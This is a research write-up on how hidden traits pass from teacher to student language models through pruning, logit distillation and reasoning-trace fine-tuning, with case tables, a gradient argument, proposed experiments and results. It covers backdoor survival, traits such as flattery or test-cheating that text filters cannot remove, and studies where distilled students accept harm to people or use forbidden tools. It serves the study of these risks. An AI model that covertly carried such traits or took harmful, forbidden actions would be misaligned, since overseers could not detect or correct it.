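In real models, the surviving weights aren't always exact copies. Muralidharan and colleagues add information from removed attention heads back into some of the remaining ones. Mistral reduces the number of channels by combining them into a smaller set that preserves as much of the variation in the activations as possible.

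### The documented cases

| Small model | Parent | Weights before and after | Teacher | Training tokens | Is the teacher the parent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minitron 8B and 4B | Nemotron-4 15B | 15.6B to 8.3B and 4.2B | Nemotron-4 15B | 94B each | Yes |
| Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B | Llama 3.1 8B base | 8B to 4.5B | Llama 3.1 8B after further training | 94B | Yes, apart from the further training |
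| Mistral-NeMo-Minitron-8B | Mistral NeMo 12B base | 12.2B to 8.4B | Mistral NeMo 12B after further training | 380B | Yes, apart from the further training |
| Nemotron Nano 9B v2 | Post-trained 12B model | 12B to 9B | The same 12B model | About 136B | Yes |
| Nemotron Nano 9B v2 Base | Presumably the 12B base | 12B to 9B | Presumably the 12B base | About 483B | Presumably |
| Llama 3.2 1B and 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | 8B to 1B and 3B | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | Up to 9T | The 8B is, the 70B isn't |
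| Ministral 3 14B | Mistral Small 3.1 Base | 24B to 14B | Mistral Small 3.1 | 1T to 3T | Yes, if the base version taught it |
| Ministral 3 8B | A 14B checkpoint | 14B to 8B | Mistral Small 3.1 | 1T to 3T | No, it is an earlier ancestor |
| Ministral 3 3B | An 8B checkpoint | 8B to 3B | Mistral Small 3.1 | 1T to 3T | No, it is an earlier ancestor |

Sreenivas and colleagues worked with models from Meta and Mistral whose pretraining data they didn't have. They found that distillation works poorly on data the teacher hasn't seen, so they first trained each teacher on about 100 billion tokens of NVIDIA's own data. The resulting students have NVIDIA's name, but their weights derive from Meta's and Mistral's models.

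For *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025), NVIDIA cut a 12B reasoning model from 62 layers to 56 and then narrowed the remaining layers, distilling the model after each step. NVIDIA probably made the 47B model in *Nemotron-H* (2025) by pruning the 56B model in the same family.

According to NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano 4B* announcement, NVIDIA pruned the 9B reasoning model further to make a 4B model, which therefore descends from the 12B model through two rounds of pruning. The 4B model's card describes it both as "trained from scratch by NVIDIA" and as "compressed from" the 9B model. The phrase "from scratch" is thus not good evidence that a model started from random weights.

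Meta's *Llama 3.2* (2024) reports that Meta cut the 1B and 3B models from Llama 3.1 8B in a single step, but doesn't specify whether that was the base or the instruction-trained version. According to a model card hosted by NVIDIA, Llama 3.2 was pretrained on up to 9 trillion tokens, which is 60% of the 15 trillion that Sreenivas and colleagues cite for Llama 3.1 8B. NVIDIA trained Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B on 94 billion tokens, less than 1% of the same 15 trillion. Meta's students may therefore have moved much further from their inherited weights than NVIDIA's did.

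On the scale of relatedness, all these students have partly inherited weights, and many are probably behaviourally matched to the parent as well.

### Whether the parent had its trait before pruning

If a developer prunes a base model and uses that same model as the teacher, the student can inherit only traits that the teacher acquired in pretraining. Minitron 8B and 4B fit this description. Any trait that appears during the student's own post-training has a separate cause.

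The parent of Nemotron Nano 9B v2 went through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and preference training before NVIDIA pruned it. A quirk from any of these stages would have been in the parent's weights, and the student would have started with whatever part survived pruning. Distillation could then restore the rest, since the teacher still had the whole quirk. However, about 70% of the text in the main distillation stages was post-training data, which might show the quirk openly, so finding it in the finished student wouldn't demonstrate hidden trait transmission.

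NVIDIA also used preference training and reinforcement learning on the 9B student, then distilled it again on about 0.4 billion tokens to recover lost performance. If the original teacher supplied the probabilities, this distillation could also have restored a trait that the student's own training had weakened.

Pruning might remove a trait by accident. The scores that decide what to prune depend on the calibration text, so a neuron that responds only to a backdoor's rare trigger could score low and be removed. A preference that works as a general shift in activations would probably be harder to remove. Nobody appears to have tested either idea, but pruning does affect skills unevenly. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B scored 48.6%, the narrower Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B scored 41.2%, and the version with half the layers scored 16.8%.

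How well further training repairs this kind of damage depends heavily on the training used. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports that the version with half the layers reached 23.9% on GSM8K after more fine-tuning, about half the unpruned model's score. With NVIDIA's instruction tuning, the same pruned model reached 71.1%, compared with 83.8% for the instruction-trained Llama 3.1 8B. What happens to a trait could also depend heavily on the later training.

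### When the teacher is not simply the parent

Mistral pruned its first student from the base version of Mistral Small 3.1, but doesn't say which version supplied the probabilities. In a test with the 3B model, Mistral found that a post-trained teacher produced a stronger student than a base teacher did, mainly in mathematics and code. If Mistral used the post-trained version for the released models, the teacher had traits absent from the student's starting weights. This would resemble the owl experiment, but with partly inherited weights and at least a trillion tokens of training on the teacher's probabilities.

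All three Ministral models learned during pretraining to match the 24B model's output probabilities. The 14B model was cut directly from the 24B model, but the 8B and 3B models were each cut from a larger student that had already been through this training. A trait that the 14B model picked up through distillation would therefore be in the 8B model's starting weights.

Mistral also tried its larger Mistral Medium 3 as the pretraining teacher for the 14B student, but the result was worse than with Small 3.1. Mistral attributes this to a "capacity gap", meaning that a stronger teacher doesn't necessarily produce a stronger student. But the student was cut from Small 3.1, so the comparison can't separate a capacity gap from the effect of using a more closely related teacher.

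In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, Mistral used Medium 3's probabilities to teach all three sizes. Mistral doesn't say how Medium 3 is related to Small 3.1. It found that students did better when taught by a version of Medium 3 that had undergone preference training than by one that hadn't, and that they kept this advantage after their own preference training. This finding concerns quality rather than hidden traits, but it shows that what a student learns from its teacher can persist through later training.

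Llama 3.2 learned from its 8B parent and from the 70B model. Sreenivas and colleagues cite the Llama 3.1 family as an example of models trained from scratch at each size, so the 70B model shares no weights with the student. A hidden trait found only in the 8B model would be more likely to pass to the student than one found only in the 70B model. Meta doesn't specify how much each teacher contributed.

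### What the theorem would need

Cloud and colleagues' theorem assumes that the student and teacher had the same weights before the teacher acquired its trait. A pruned student has never had all of the teacher's weights, so its outputs differ from the teacher's even when the teacher lacks the trait.

A developer could prune the parent to make a student, then train the parent further to make the teacher. Sreenivas and colleagues tested this order by training a student cut from the original model to imitate a teacher that was still being adapted to the new data. This worked about as well as adapting the teacher first.

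Let Δ be the small change that gives the teacher its trait, and let *P*Δ be the part of it that falls on weights the student still has. On an input *x*, pruning has changed the output by some amount, so let *r(x)* be the original parent's output minus the student's. Let *g(x)* and *gₛ(x)* be the gradients of the parent's and the student's outputs. With the squared-error loss used earlier, the inner product of the student's first step with *P*Δ is

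*η* (*r(x)* + *g(x)*·Δ) (*gₛ(x)*·*P*Δ)

Without pruning, *r(x)* is zero and the two dot products are equal, so the result is the square from the original proof. With pruning, the argument carries over only if two conditions hold on average over the training inputs. First, the trait change, acting through the surviving weights alone, must push the student's output in the same direction as it pushes the teacher's. Second, the pruning error must not push the student's output more strongly in the opposite direction.

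If the parent in the four-neuron example acquires its trait after pruning, the teacher outputs 1.8 on (1, 0) and the student outputs 1.5. If only the output weights train, the inner product is *η* × 0.3 × 0.4, or +0.12*η*. A control student taught by the original parent would get −0.08*η*, so the trait contributes +0.20*η*. But if the trait training had lowered the output weight of neuron 2, which the student lacks, by 5 instead of raising it by 1, the contribution would be −0.04*η* and the student would move away from the trait.

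Distillation reduces the pruning error gradually. In the digit classifier, Kitkana and Arora found that the imitation update agreed best with the trait early in training, when digit recognition also improved fastest. In a pruned student, early training mainly corrects the pruning error. By the time the student's outputs are close to the teacher's, its weights may have moved too far for the theorem's approximation to hold.

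### A test for pruned students

No published experiment appears to have tested hidden trait transmission in pruned language models. The closest evidence comes from Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, which differ in size and were pretrained separately. Preferences passed between them, but usually weakly. A pruned student keeps some of its parent's weights, so transfer seems likely to be stronger than between the Pythia models.

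A direct test could use the following steps.

1. Fine-tune one copy of a base model on documents that express a preference for an animal. Fine-tune a placebo copy on documents that mention no animals, as *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* describes for its controls.
2. Decide which parts to remove using the original model, and cut the same parts from all three models.
3. Measure the preference in each pruned model before distillation, to find out how much survived in the weights.
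4. Distil the biased teacher into the pruned original. Use text without animals, and leave animal names out of the loss. Repeat with the placebo teacher.
5. Do the same with a student of equal size that starts from random weights.

If the pruned student acquired the preference and the randomly initialized student didn't, the inherited weights would be the likely reason. But a pruned student also learns to imitate its teacher much faster, so the researchers would need to compare the two students at the same distillation loss.

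Researchers could also compare two ways of pruning. The two versions of Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B have the same parent, almost the same number of weights and the same amount of distillation. One has half the parent's layers but keeps the full width of the parent's output layer. The other is narrower and loses a quarter of that layer's columns. If matching output layers matter most, as Brockers and colleagues' classifier experiments suggest, the version with half the layers should acquire a hidden preference more readily, even though it is worse at mathematics.

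## Smaller models trained from scratch on a larger sibling's probabilities

Many developers train a small model from scratch on the next-token probabilities of a larger model in the same family. Unlike a pruned student, which keeps some of its parent's weights, this student shares no weights with its teacher, though the two share a tokenizer and much of their training data. In experiments on small models, a preference still passed between most such pairs, but much of the signal was probably not hidden.

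### Why two sizes of one model cannot start from the same weights

A model's weights fill matrices whose shapes depend on its width, or number of channels. The output layer, for example, has one row per vocabulary token and one column per channel. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 2* (2024) gives a width of 2,304 for the 2B model, 3,584 for the 9B and 4,608 for the 27B. With a vocabulary of 256,128 tokens, the output layer has 590 million weights in the 2B model and 918 million in the 9B, so one can't be a copy of the other. Using the same random seed doesn't give the models a shared initialization, because the same random numbers fill matrices of different shapes.

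Other dimensions can match by coincidence. According to Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B both have 36 layers and 32 query heads, yet Qwen3-8B has about twice as many weights.

Two models with different shapes can't start from identical weights, but the smaller one could still inherit some of the larger one's weights through pruning. Each attention head in Gemma 2 27B has size 128, compared with 256 in the 9B, so Google can't have made the 9B's heads just by trimming the 27B's. The 2B model is no larger than the 9B in any listed dimension, so its shape would allow it to have been pruned from the 9B. But Google doesn't describe pruning either small model, and both probably started from random weights.

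A shared tokenizer makes siblings convenient teachers, because logit distillation compares the two models' probabilities token by token. Siblings can still differ slightly in the number of outputs. *Inherited or Learned?* (2026), a study of backdoors in distilled models, reports that Gemma 3 4B has 64 more output slots than Gemma 3 1B. One stands for images and the other 63 have no tokenizer entry. The researchers dropped all 64 and rescaled the teacher's remaining probabilities before training the smaller model on them.

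### Google's and Meta's models

Google trained Gemma 2 27B to predict the next token in 13 trillion tokens of existing text. It trained the 9B and 2B models to match a teacher's probabilities, on 8 trillion and 2 trillion tokens respectively, using the logit-distillation loss given earlier. In a preliminary test on 500 billion tokens, a 2B model taught by a 7B model averaged 67.7 on three benchmarks, compared with 60.3 for one trained without a teacher.

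Google doesn't name the teacher for the released models, but says the test's size ratio resembles "our target distillation from 27B to 9B". The 27B model was therefore probably the 9B's teacher. The 2B's teacher is less clear. Gemma 2 has the same tokenizer as Google's Gemini models, so a Gemini model could also have supplied the probabilities.

A larger model taught the students again in post-training. It generated most of the responses for supervised fine-tuning and also scored the students' own outputs. *Gemma 2* doesn't specify whether this model was the teacher from pretraining.

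Google filtered out synthetic responses with faults such as "mistaken self-identification", for example when a model gives another model's name. The filter works on text, so in on-policy distillation, if the student writes "I am", the teacher's next-word probabilities can still favour the teacher's own name.

*Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) says Google used distillation in both pretraining and post-training across the next generation, the Gemma 3 family, which runs from 1B to 27B parameters. If that includes the 27B model, its teacher can't have been a larger Gemma 3 model, because Google released none.

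Gemini Flash models are the smaller, faster models in Google's commercial line. According to Google's technical report on Gemini 1.5, Gemini 1.5 Pro was the teacher for Gemini 1.5 Flash. According to its Gemini 2.5 report, Google saves storage by training models of Flash size and below on an approximation of the teacher's distribution that keeps only *k* tokens at each position. Google does not disclose the value of *k*, the models' dimensions, or their starting weights, including whether a Flash model inherits any weights from its teacher.

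Meta used co-distillation for Llama 4 Maverick, meaning that the student learned from a teacher that was still in training. Maverick has 402 billion weights and uses 17 billion for each token. According to Meta's April 2025 announcement, the teacher was Llama 4 Behemoth, a much larger model, and the loss combined Behemoth's probabilities with the actual next tokens. The probabilities came mostly from Behemoth's pretraining, so they could carry traits from that stage but not from later post-training. Meta hasn't disclosed whether the two models share starting weights.

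### Qwen3's two phases

Alibaba uses a larger sibling's probabilities later, in post-training. It pretrained every size of Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens, and *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes no transfer of weights between sizes. The flagship models then went through four stages of post-training. Six smaller models, from 0.6B to 30B, instead learned from larger siblings, which Alibaba calls strong-to-weak distillation.

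1. In the off-policy phase, the student trains on responses that teacher models wrote, some with written reasoning and some without. This is hard-label distillation.
2. In the on-policy phase, the student writes its own responses. Training moves its probabilities towards those of Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B by minimising the KL divergence.

Alibaba reports that this gives better results than the four-stage process in a tenth of the computing time. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same two phases for the smaller models in Alibaba's vision-language family.

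The two phases pose different risks. The first resembles the experiments that trained a Pythia model on number lists from a Pythia model of a different size, where transfer was usually weak. In the second, the student receives the teacher's probabilities.

Qwen2.5 models also generated trillions of tokens of text, including textbooks, instructions and code, for the pretraining corpus that all sizes of Qwen3 share. If Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-4B showed the same quirk, both might have picked it up from that text, so the match wouldn't prove that the smaller model got it from the larger one.

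Researchers outside Alibaba also distil within the Qwen3 family. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) uses on-policy distillation to train Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B on mathematics, with a later release of Qwen3-30B-A3B as the teacher. The original Qwen3-30B-A3B was one of Alibaba's six students, so this teacher and its students may all have learned from the same larger models beforehand.

| Student | Teacher | Signal | Student's starting weights |
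|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | A larger model, probably Gemma 2 27B for the 9B | Probabilities in pretraining, then both text and probabilities | Probably random |
| Six smaller Qwen3 models | Larger models, with Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B in the on-policy phase | Text, then probabilities, both after pretraining | A separately pretrained base for each size |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Distillation | Undisclosed |
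| Llama 4 Maverick | Llama 4 Behemoth | Probabilities combined with the actual next tokens, in pretraining | Undisclosed |

### A preference that passed between sizes and families

Most of these pairs appear to belong in the sixth row of the scale of relatedness, which covers models with the same recipe but separate weights. The digit classifier showed no transfer in that case, and Cloud and colleagues found none between GPT-4.1 and its mini and nano versions. Neither test trained a language model on the teacher's probabilities.

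*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reports experiments that did. The researchers fine-tuned teachers on about 8,000 synthetic documents to prefer an animal, then trained students by on-policy distillation. The student read the first 64 tokens of an ordinary document and wrote up to 128 more, and the loss was the reverse KL between student and teacher over their full shared vocabulary. Control students learned from placebo teachers without the preference.

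The researchers first tested preferences for bears and lions by pairing ten Pythia-160M models as teachers and students in all 100 combinations. Every student gave the preferred animal a higher probability than its control did, whether or not the student and teacher shared a base model.

They then tested 30 pairs of different models, including Pythia models of several sizes, Pythia with AMD's OLMo-1B, and Qwen2.5-0.5B with Qwen3-0.6B. In 26 pairs, the student's preference for bears rose by an average of at least two percentage points, and the gain was statistically distinguishable from zero. In 13 pairs, the student gained more than it did from a teacher made from its own base model. When OLMo-1B taught Pythia-410M or Pythia-1B, the difference was about 30 points.

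A stronger preference in the teacher can't fully explain this, because in five of those 13 pairs the teacher from a different base had a weaker preference for bears than the same-base teacher did.

All four failures involved the smallest student, Pythia-160M, and a teacher with at least a billion weights. They may be specific to Pythia-160M rather than common to small students, so they may offer little reassurance about strong-to-weak distillation, which also trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. Pythia-160M picked up little even from Pythia-410M, while transfer among the 1B, 1.4B and 2.8B models showed no clear difference whether the teacher was larger or smaller than the student. Even Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest of Alibaba's six students, is nearly four times the size of Pythia-160M.

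Unlike these experiments, Gemma 2's pretraining used text from existing documents, and its loss was the forward KL, up to a term that doesn't affect training. Tang and colleagues also tested this combination, and the preference transferred from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M. When the loss included every token, the transfer was slightly stronger than through text the student generated.

These experiments also started with pretrained students, and the researchers trained only a small LoRA adapter on at most 2.6 million tokens of continuations. Gemma 2 9B's training adjusted all its weights, using probabilities over 8 trillion tokens. Much longer training would give a weak signal more time to affect the student, but it would also teach the student a great deal that could override that signal.

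### How much of the signal names the trait

For logit distillation with the forward KL, the derivative of the loss with respect to the student's score for token *a* is

*p*(*a*) − *q*(*a*)

where *p* is the student's probability and *q* the teacher's. If the teacher gives "bear" a higher probability than the student does, training raises the student's score for "bear", however different the two models' weights are.

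Tang and colleagues discarded any continuation that contained the target animal, a word associated with it, or the name of any other animal on a list of 98. This removed about 25% of the continuations by students of biased teachers and about 4% of the controls'. Another language model then checked samples of the remaining text and flagged references to the target animal in 0.29% of the students' continuations and 0.09% of the controls'.

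However, the animal's name remained in the teacher's probabilities. Words related to the target animal appeared among the teacher's ten most likely tokens more than a hundred times as often as before fine-tuning.

Removing the name separates a visible signal from a hidden one. In a simplified example of this, only three words can follow "Behind the shed we found a", and two teachers favour bears.

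| | "bear" | "key" | "coin" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 1% | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| First teacher | 4% | 48% | 48% |
| Second teacher | 4% | 50% | 46% |

If a developer removes "bear" and rescales the other probabilities, the student and the first teacher both give "key" and "coin" 50% each, so the student has nothing left to learn from that teacher. The second teacher now gives "key" 52.1% and "coin" 47.9%, so the student still learns to favour "key". The student can acquire the love of bears this way only if its own weights happen to link "key" with bears, and that would be hidden trait transmission.

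In the test described earlier, removing the animal names left almost no transfer from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M. Much of the transfer between different models was therefore probably not hidden trait transmission, because the training signal included the trait's name.

That conclusion is based on a narrow test. For this pair, the researchers removed the names only when the loss covered the teacher's ten most likely tokens or its single most likely one. If the loss covered the whole vocabulary, more of the preference might survive the removal, since the student would see many more unrelated tokens. The test also doesn't cover the other pairs in which the preference passed. Transfer between copies of one model partly survived the removal, but some of what remained could have come from related words that stayed in the loss.

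The distinction matters less for developers than for the theory. A text filter can't block this route, because deleting sentences about bears doesn't remove "bear" from the teacher's probabilities. Removing the tokens from the loss requires the developer to know the trait, and the trait must have its own words. This could work for a preference for bears, which have only a few names, but not for a tendency to flatter users or cheat on tests, which has no specific words to remove.

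For some Gemini models, Google keeps only the teacher's most likely tokens. This isn't a safeguard either, because shortening the list of tokens could strengthen transfer in the Pythia experiments.

### Whether long imitation makes a small model receptive

A small model trained on a larger one's probabilities for trillions of tokens may end up behaviourally matched to it. Cloud and colleagues include behaviourally matched models in their condition for transfer, based on their digit classifier experiment. If the same holds for language models, distillation could let a student pick up hidden traits from text its teacher generates later, even though the two never shared weights. This is a conjecture, and the argument for it has a gap.

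Accidental links between numbers and traits differ between separately trained models. A student trained on its teacher's full probabilities copies many small details that it would learn only slowly from ordinary text. If it also copies the accidental links, the teacher's number lists would affect it much as they affect a copy of the teacher.

Two models can give the same outputs and still change differently in training. For example, a teacher might use one weight, *u*, to set both a number output and a trait output, while its student uses separate weights, *v*₁ for the number and *v*₂ for the trait. If all three weights start at 1, the models' outputs match. Suppose trait training then raises *u* to 1.2, and the student is trained to imitate the teacher's new number output. This raises *v*₁ to 1.2 but leaves *v*₂ at 1, so the student acquires none of the trait.

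Unlike in this example, a language model's outputs also vary with context. A teacher may predict slightly different numbers after a passage by someone who loves owls than after other passages. A student that matches the teacher in both contexts has learned how the numbers change with the preference. This could help the student pick up the teacher's trait when the trait comes from a system prompt, which is itself a context. It is less clear whether this would help when fine-tuning has changed the teacher's weights, or whether ordinary pretraining text contains enough such contexts.

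The order of training matters too. Gemma 2's small models fit the conjecture best because they learned from a teacher's probabilities throughout pretraining and then trained on responses that a larger model wrote. Qwen3's students trained on their teachers' text before learning from the teachers' probabilities, so any matching from the on-policy phase would make a difference only if the student later trained on more of the teacher's text.

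One of Tang and colleagues' results is very weak evidence that Qwen3's earlier training on text by Qwen2.5 models made it more receptive to their traits. Qwen2.5-0.5B passed more of the bear preference to Qwen3-0.6B than it received in return. But the researchers used a learning rate four times as high for the Qwen3 student, and the student could learn the preference directly from the probabilities the teacher gave to the word "bear".

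A better experiment could build on Google's preliminary test, which trained two 2B models on the same amount of text, one distilled from a 7B model and one without a teacher. A researcher with a similar pair could give the 7B model a preference for owls, have it write number lists, and train both small models on those lists. As a control, a second copy of each small model would train on lists from the unmodified 7B model. If only the distilled model came to prefer owls, its earlier training to imitate the 7B model would be the likely cause, since neither small model would share weights with the teacher and the lists would include no probabilities that could directly reveal the preference.

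## Reasoning traces distilled into another company's base model

When a developer fine-tunes one company's base model on reasoning written by another company's model, the two models may share neither a tokenizer nor much training data, whereas a small sibling usually shares both with its teacher. Most such pairs belong in the last row of the scale of relatedness, where preferences can pass through number lists but the effect is usually weak. However, reasoning traces contain far more than numbers, and a student may learn its teacher's habits from them in more ordinary ways.

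### DeepSeek-R1's six students

DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on the roughly 800,000 examples it had assembled for R1. It trained each model for two to three epochs with supervised fine-tuning, which is hard-label distillation, and used no reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* identifies the exact weights each model started from.

| Student | Starting weights | Score on AIME 2024 |
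|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0% |

R1 descends from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a mixture-of-experts model that DeepSeek pretrained itself, so none of the six distilled models shares weights with R1. They still learned a great deal from its visible reasoning, which shows that a student doesn't need its teacher's weights to do so. The distilled Qwen2.5-32B scored 72.6% on AIME, compared with 47.0% for a version that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps.

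DeepSeek assembled the students' training examples before it finished R1, mostly using the intermediate model Dev2. The students therefore never trained on text from the finished R1, so their names are slightly misleading about the teacher. If R1 picked up a quirk in its final stage of reinforcement learning, these examples could not have passed it on.

Some of DeepSeek's habits are plainly visible in the data. The examples include what DeepSeek calls "self-cognition", presumably questions about the model itself, so a Qwen-based student that claims to come from DeepSeek could have learned this from an explicit statement. DeepSeek also designed R1 to write "I" more often than R1-Zero, which tends to write "we" or avoid pronouns, after finding that users prefer reasoning in the first person. A student that writes the same way as R1 is imitating a visible style, which doesn't count as hidden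 trait transmission.

No published study appears to have tested whether a hidden trait passed to any of the six students. The results would be hardest to interpret for the 70B student, because it started from an instruction-tuned model and already had whatever traits Meta's post-training gave it.

### Open datasets and models behind an interface

Developers can also train on reasoning data that someone else has published. Some take only the questions from an open dataset and choose their own teacher to answer them. For example, Tang and Yen (2026) used their own teachers in *Imprinting* to answer questions from NaturalReasoning, a dataset of 2.8 million questions. Others train on solutions that a model has already written. Developers who use the same published solutions share a teacher but may train different students, so the same file can be same-base data for one developer and cross-family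 data for another.

A developer can instead query a model through an interface that returns only text. Some companies hide their model's reasoning and show only an answer with a short explanation. *Stepwise-Querying* (Yu, Wang and Wang, 2026) describes a way to get detailed solutions from such a model.

1. Ask the teacher for an answer and a short list of numbered steps.
2. For each step, send a separate query asking the teacher to derive it from the problem, check it and correct any mistake.
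3. Join the expanded steps, and discard solutions with unresolved contradictions.
4. Fine-tune the student to produce the full solution from the problem alone.

If the problem is √((*x* − 1)²) = 2, the teacher might first answer *x* = 3, which is correct but incomplete. The second query is meant to make it find *x* = −1 as well.

Yu and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 as teachers, only to generate text, and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as students. Their method scored best in 14 of 16 comparisons with three earlier methods. They measured mathematics and coding, not traits, but their results show that hiding a model's reasoning doesn't stop others from training on long solutions it has written.

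Tang and Yen used text from closed models to train models from Alibaba, Mistral and IBM. They trained their teachers on 22 scenarios written by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. To make students safer, they used 5,000 preference pairs containing material written by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither company has disclosed its model's starting weights, but nothing suggests that either model shares a base with any of the models trained on their text.

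A company can also train on a competitor's outputs without meaning to. DeepSeek found that some web pages in V3-Base's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and acknowledged that V3-Base may have learned indirectly from those models. For one experiment, DeepSeek chose the older Qwen2-Math-7B because it was released before OpenAI's first reasoning model, so its training data could not have included such a model's reasoning. With newer base models, a developer can't be sure that the chosen teacher is the first reasoning model to influence the student.

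### When the name points to the wrong base

A model's name may not show whose weights it started from. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B has DeepSeek's name but started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. If a developer fine-tunes Qwen2.5-32B on solutions written by R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the teacher and student started from the same weights. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B have similar names and the same training data but started from different weights.

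A chain of distillation steps could help a trait spread. Suppose a preference passes weakly from DeepSeek's model to one Qwen2.5-32B student. If that student then teaches other copies of Qwen2.5-32B, the teacher and its students share a base model, which makes transfer much more reliable.

QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, is a less certain case. Qwen's *QwQ-32B* model card describes it as "based on Qwen2.5", and NVIDIA's *qwen / qwq-32b* page uses almost the same wording, but neither names a checkpoint. Qwen lists 64 layers, 40 query heads and 8 key-value heads for both QwQ-32B and the Qwen2.5-32B base model, and both have 32.5 billion weights.

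QwQ-32B therefore probably started from Qwen2.5-32B, but matching dimensions can't prove it, because two separate pretraining runs can use the same architecture. If it did, a project that fine-tunes Qwen2.5-32B on QwQ's solutions starts from the same weights as QwQ. A project that starts from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct is in the second row of the scale, because QwQ and the Instruct model were fine-tuned separately from the same base. A project that starts from Qwen2.5-7B doesn't share a base with QwQ, because a 7B model can't have the same starting weights as a 32B one. All three projects could accurately describe their result as a Qwen model distilled from QwQ.

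### Teachers that weigh harm differently

Tang and Yen tested whether a student with a different base is protected from its teacher's traits when the data are correct answers to ordinary questions. (This Tang is not the first author of *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*.)

The researchers made their teachers from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and Mistral's Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. Each of the 22 scenarios is an unfinished sentence with two possible endings. One begins, "When a change carries a two percent chance of injury, I". In the cautious ending, the speaker holds the change until the risk is gone, and in the other, the speaker treats two percent as low enough to proceed. The researchers trained one copy of each model on the cautious endings to make a harm-avoiding teacher, and another on the opposite endings to make a harm-accepting teacher. During training, they pushed each model's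 activations toward the ending it was supposed to reject, so that it had to learn to choose the intended ending anyway.

ManagerBench measured the trait by having the model run an operation and choose between its goal and avoiding a stated risk to people. Qwen3-32B avoided the harm in 50.6% of scenarios before this training. The harm-avoiding version did so in 56.3% and the harm-accepting version in 24.9%. Neither version changed significantly in general ability or in how often it complied with harmful requests.

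The teachers then answered questions from a pool of 16,364 in science, technology and mathematics. The researchers kept only questions that every version of a teacher had answered correctly at least once, which left 6,943 for the Qwen3 teachers. Each student trained on one teacher's correct answers, and all the students of one teacher family saw the same questions. The data contained no harmful requests and no refusals.

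The students were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Mistral's Ministral-8B and IBM's Granite-4.1-8B. All are much smaller than the teachers, so none can share their starting weights. Qwen2.5-7B is still fairly close to Qwen3-32B, because the two have nearly the same vocabulary and Qwen3's pretraining included text written by Qwen2.5 models. Granite is the better test of transfer between families.

The table shows how often each student avoided harm, in percent. The gap is the difference between the students of the harm-avoiding and harm-accepting teachers, calculated before rounding.

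| Teacher's base | Student | Before distillation | Harm-accepting teacher | Unmodified teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3 | 31.0 | 45.6 | 58.7 | 27.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | Ministral-8B | 14.0 | 18.9 | 25.1 | 34.2 | 15.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1 | 28.1 | 44.7 | 51.5 | 23.5 |
| Mistral-Small | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3 | 30.8 | 26.6 | 44.3 | 13.5 |
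| Mistral-Small | Ministral-8B | 14.0 | 10.4 | 11.3 | 16.4 | 6.0 |
| Mistral-Small | Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1 | 30.3 | 31.0 | 30.7 | 0.3 |

### How much the students picked up

The two largest gaps came from the strongest of three training runs. In the other two, the gaps were 18.7 and 23.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B, and 18.6 and 16.7 for Granite. Even so, having a different base did not protect these students. Qwen2.5-7B's average gap was about three-quarters of the difference between the two Qwen3 teachers, and Granite's was about three-fifths.

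The Mistral teachers had much less effect, though they differed from each other by 26.8 points, nearly as much as the Qwen3 teachers did. They influenced Qwen2.5-7B more than Ministral-8B, which is also a Mistral model, and had almost no effect on Granite. Tang and Yen did not isolate the cause.

The harm-accepting teachers did less damage than the gaps suggest. Distillation from the unmodified Qwen3-32B made all three students more cautious. Students of its harm-accepting version mostly did not gain this caution, but none became significantly less cautious than before distillation. A developer who compared such a student only with its pre-distillation version might notice nothing wrong.

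One drawback was that students of the harm-avoiding teachers were also generally less willing to pursue the goal even when only property was at risk. Compliance with harmful requests showed no consistent pattern across teachers. The students seem to have learned a particular way of weighing harm against results, rather than becoming safer or less safe overall.

The difference also appeared in some tests with tools. PropensityBench gives a model a safe tool that keeps failing and a forbidden one that would work. When the forbidden tool's name revealed the harm, Granite used it in 74.7% of the scenarios where it called any tool after learning from the harm-accepting teacher, and in 68.1% after learning from the harm-avoiding one. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 30.6% and 25.5%. The Granite result depends on how one scores unfinished scenarios.

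Later preference training on 5,000 general safety comparisons reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Afterward, the Granite student trained on the harm-accepting teacher's answers avoided harm in 65.5% of scenarios, compared with 72.5% for the unmodified teacher's student. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rates were 39.3% and 52.1%. Mixing in answers from the unmodified teacher worked better. When half of the answers came from that teacher, Qwen2.5-7B was statistically indistinguishable from a student trained on that teacher's answers alone, while for Granite this took three-quarters.

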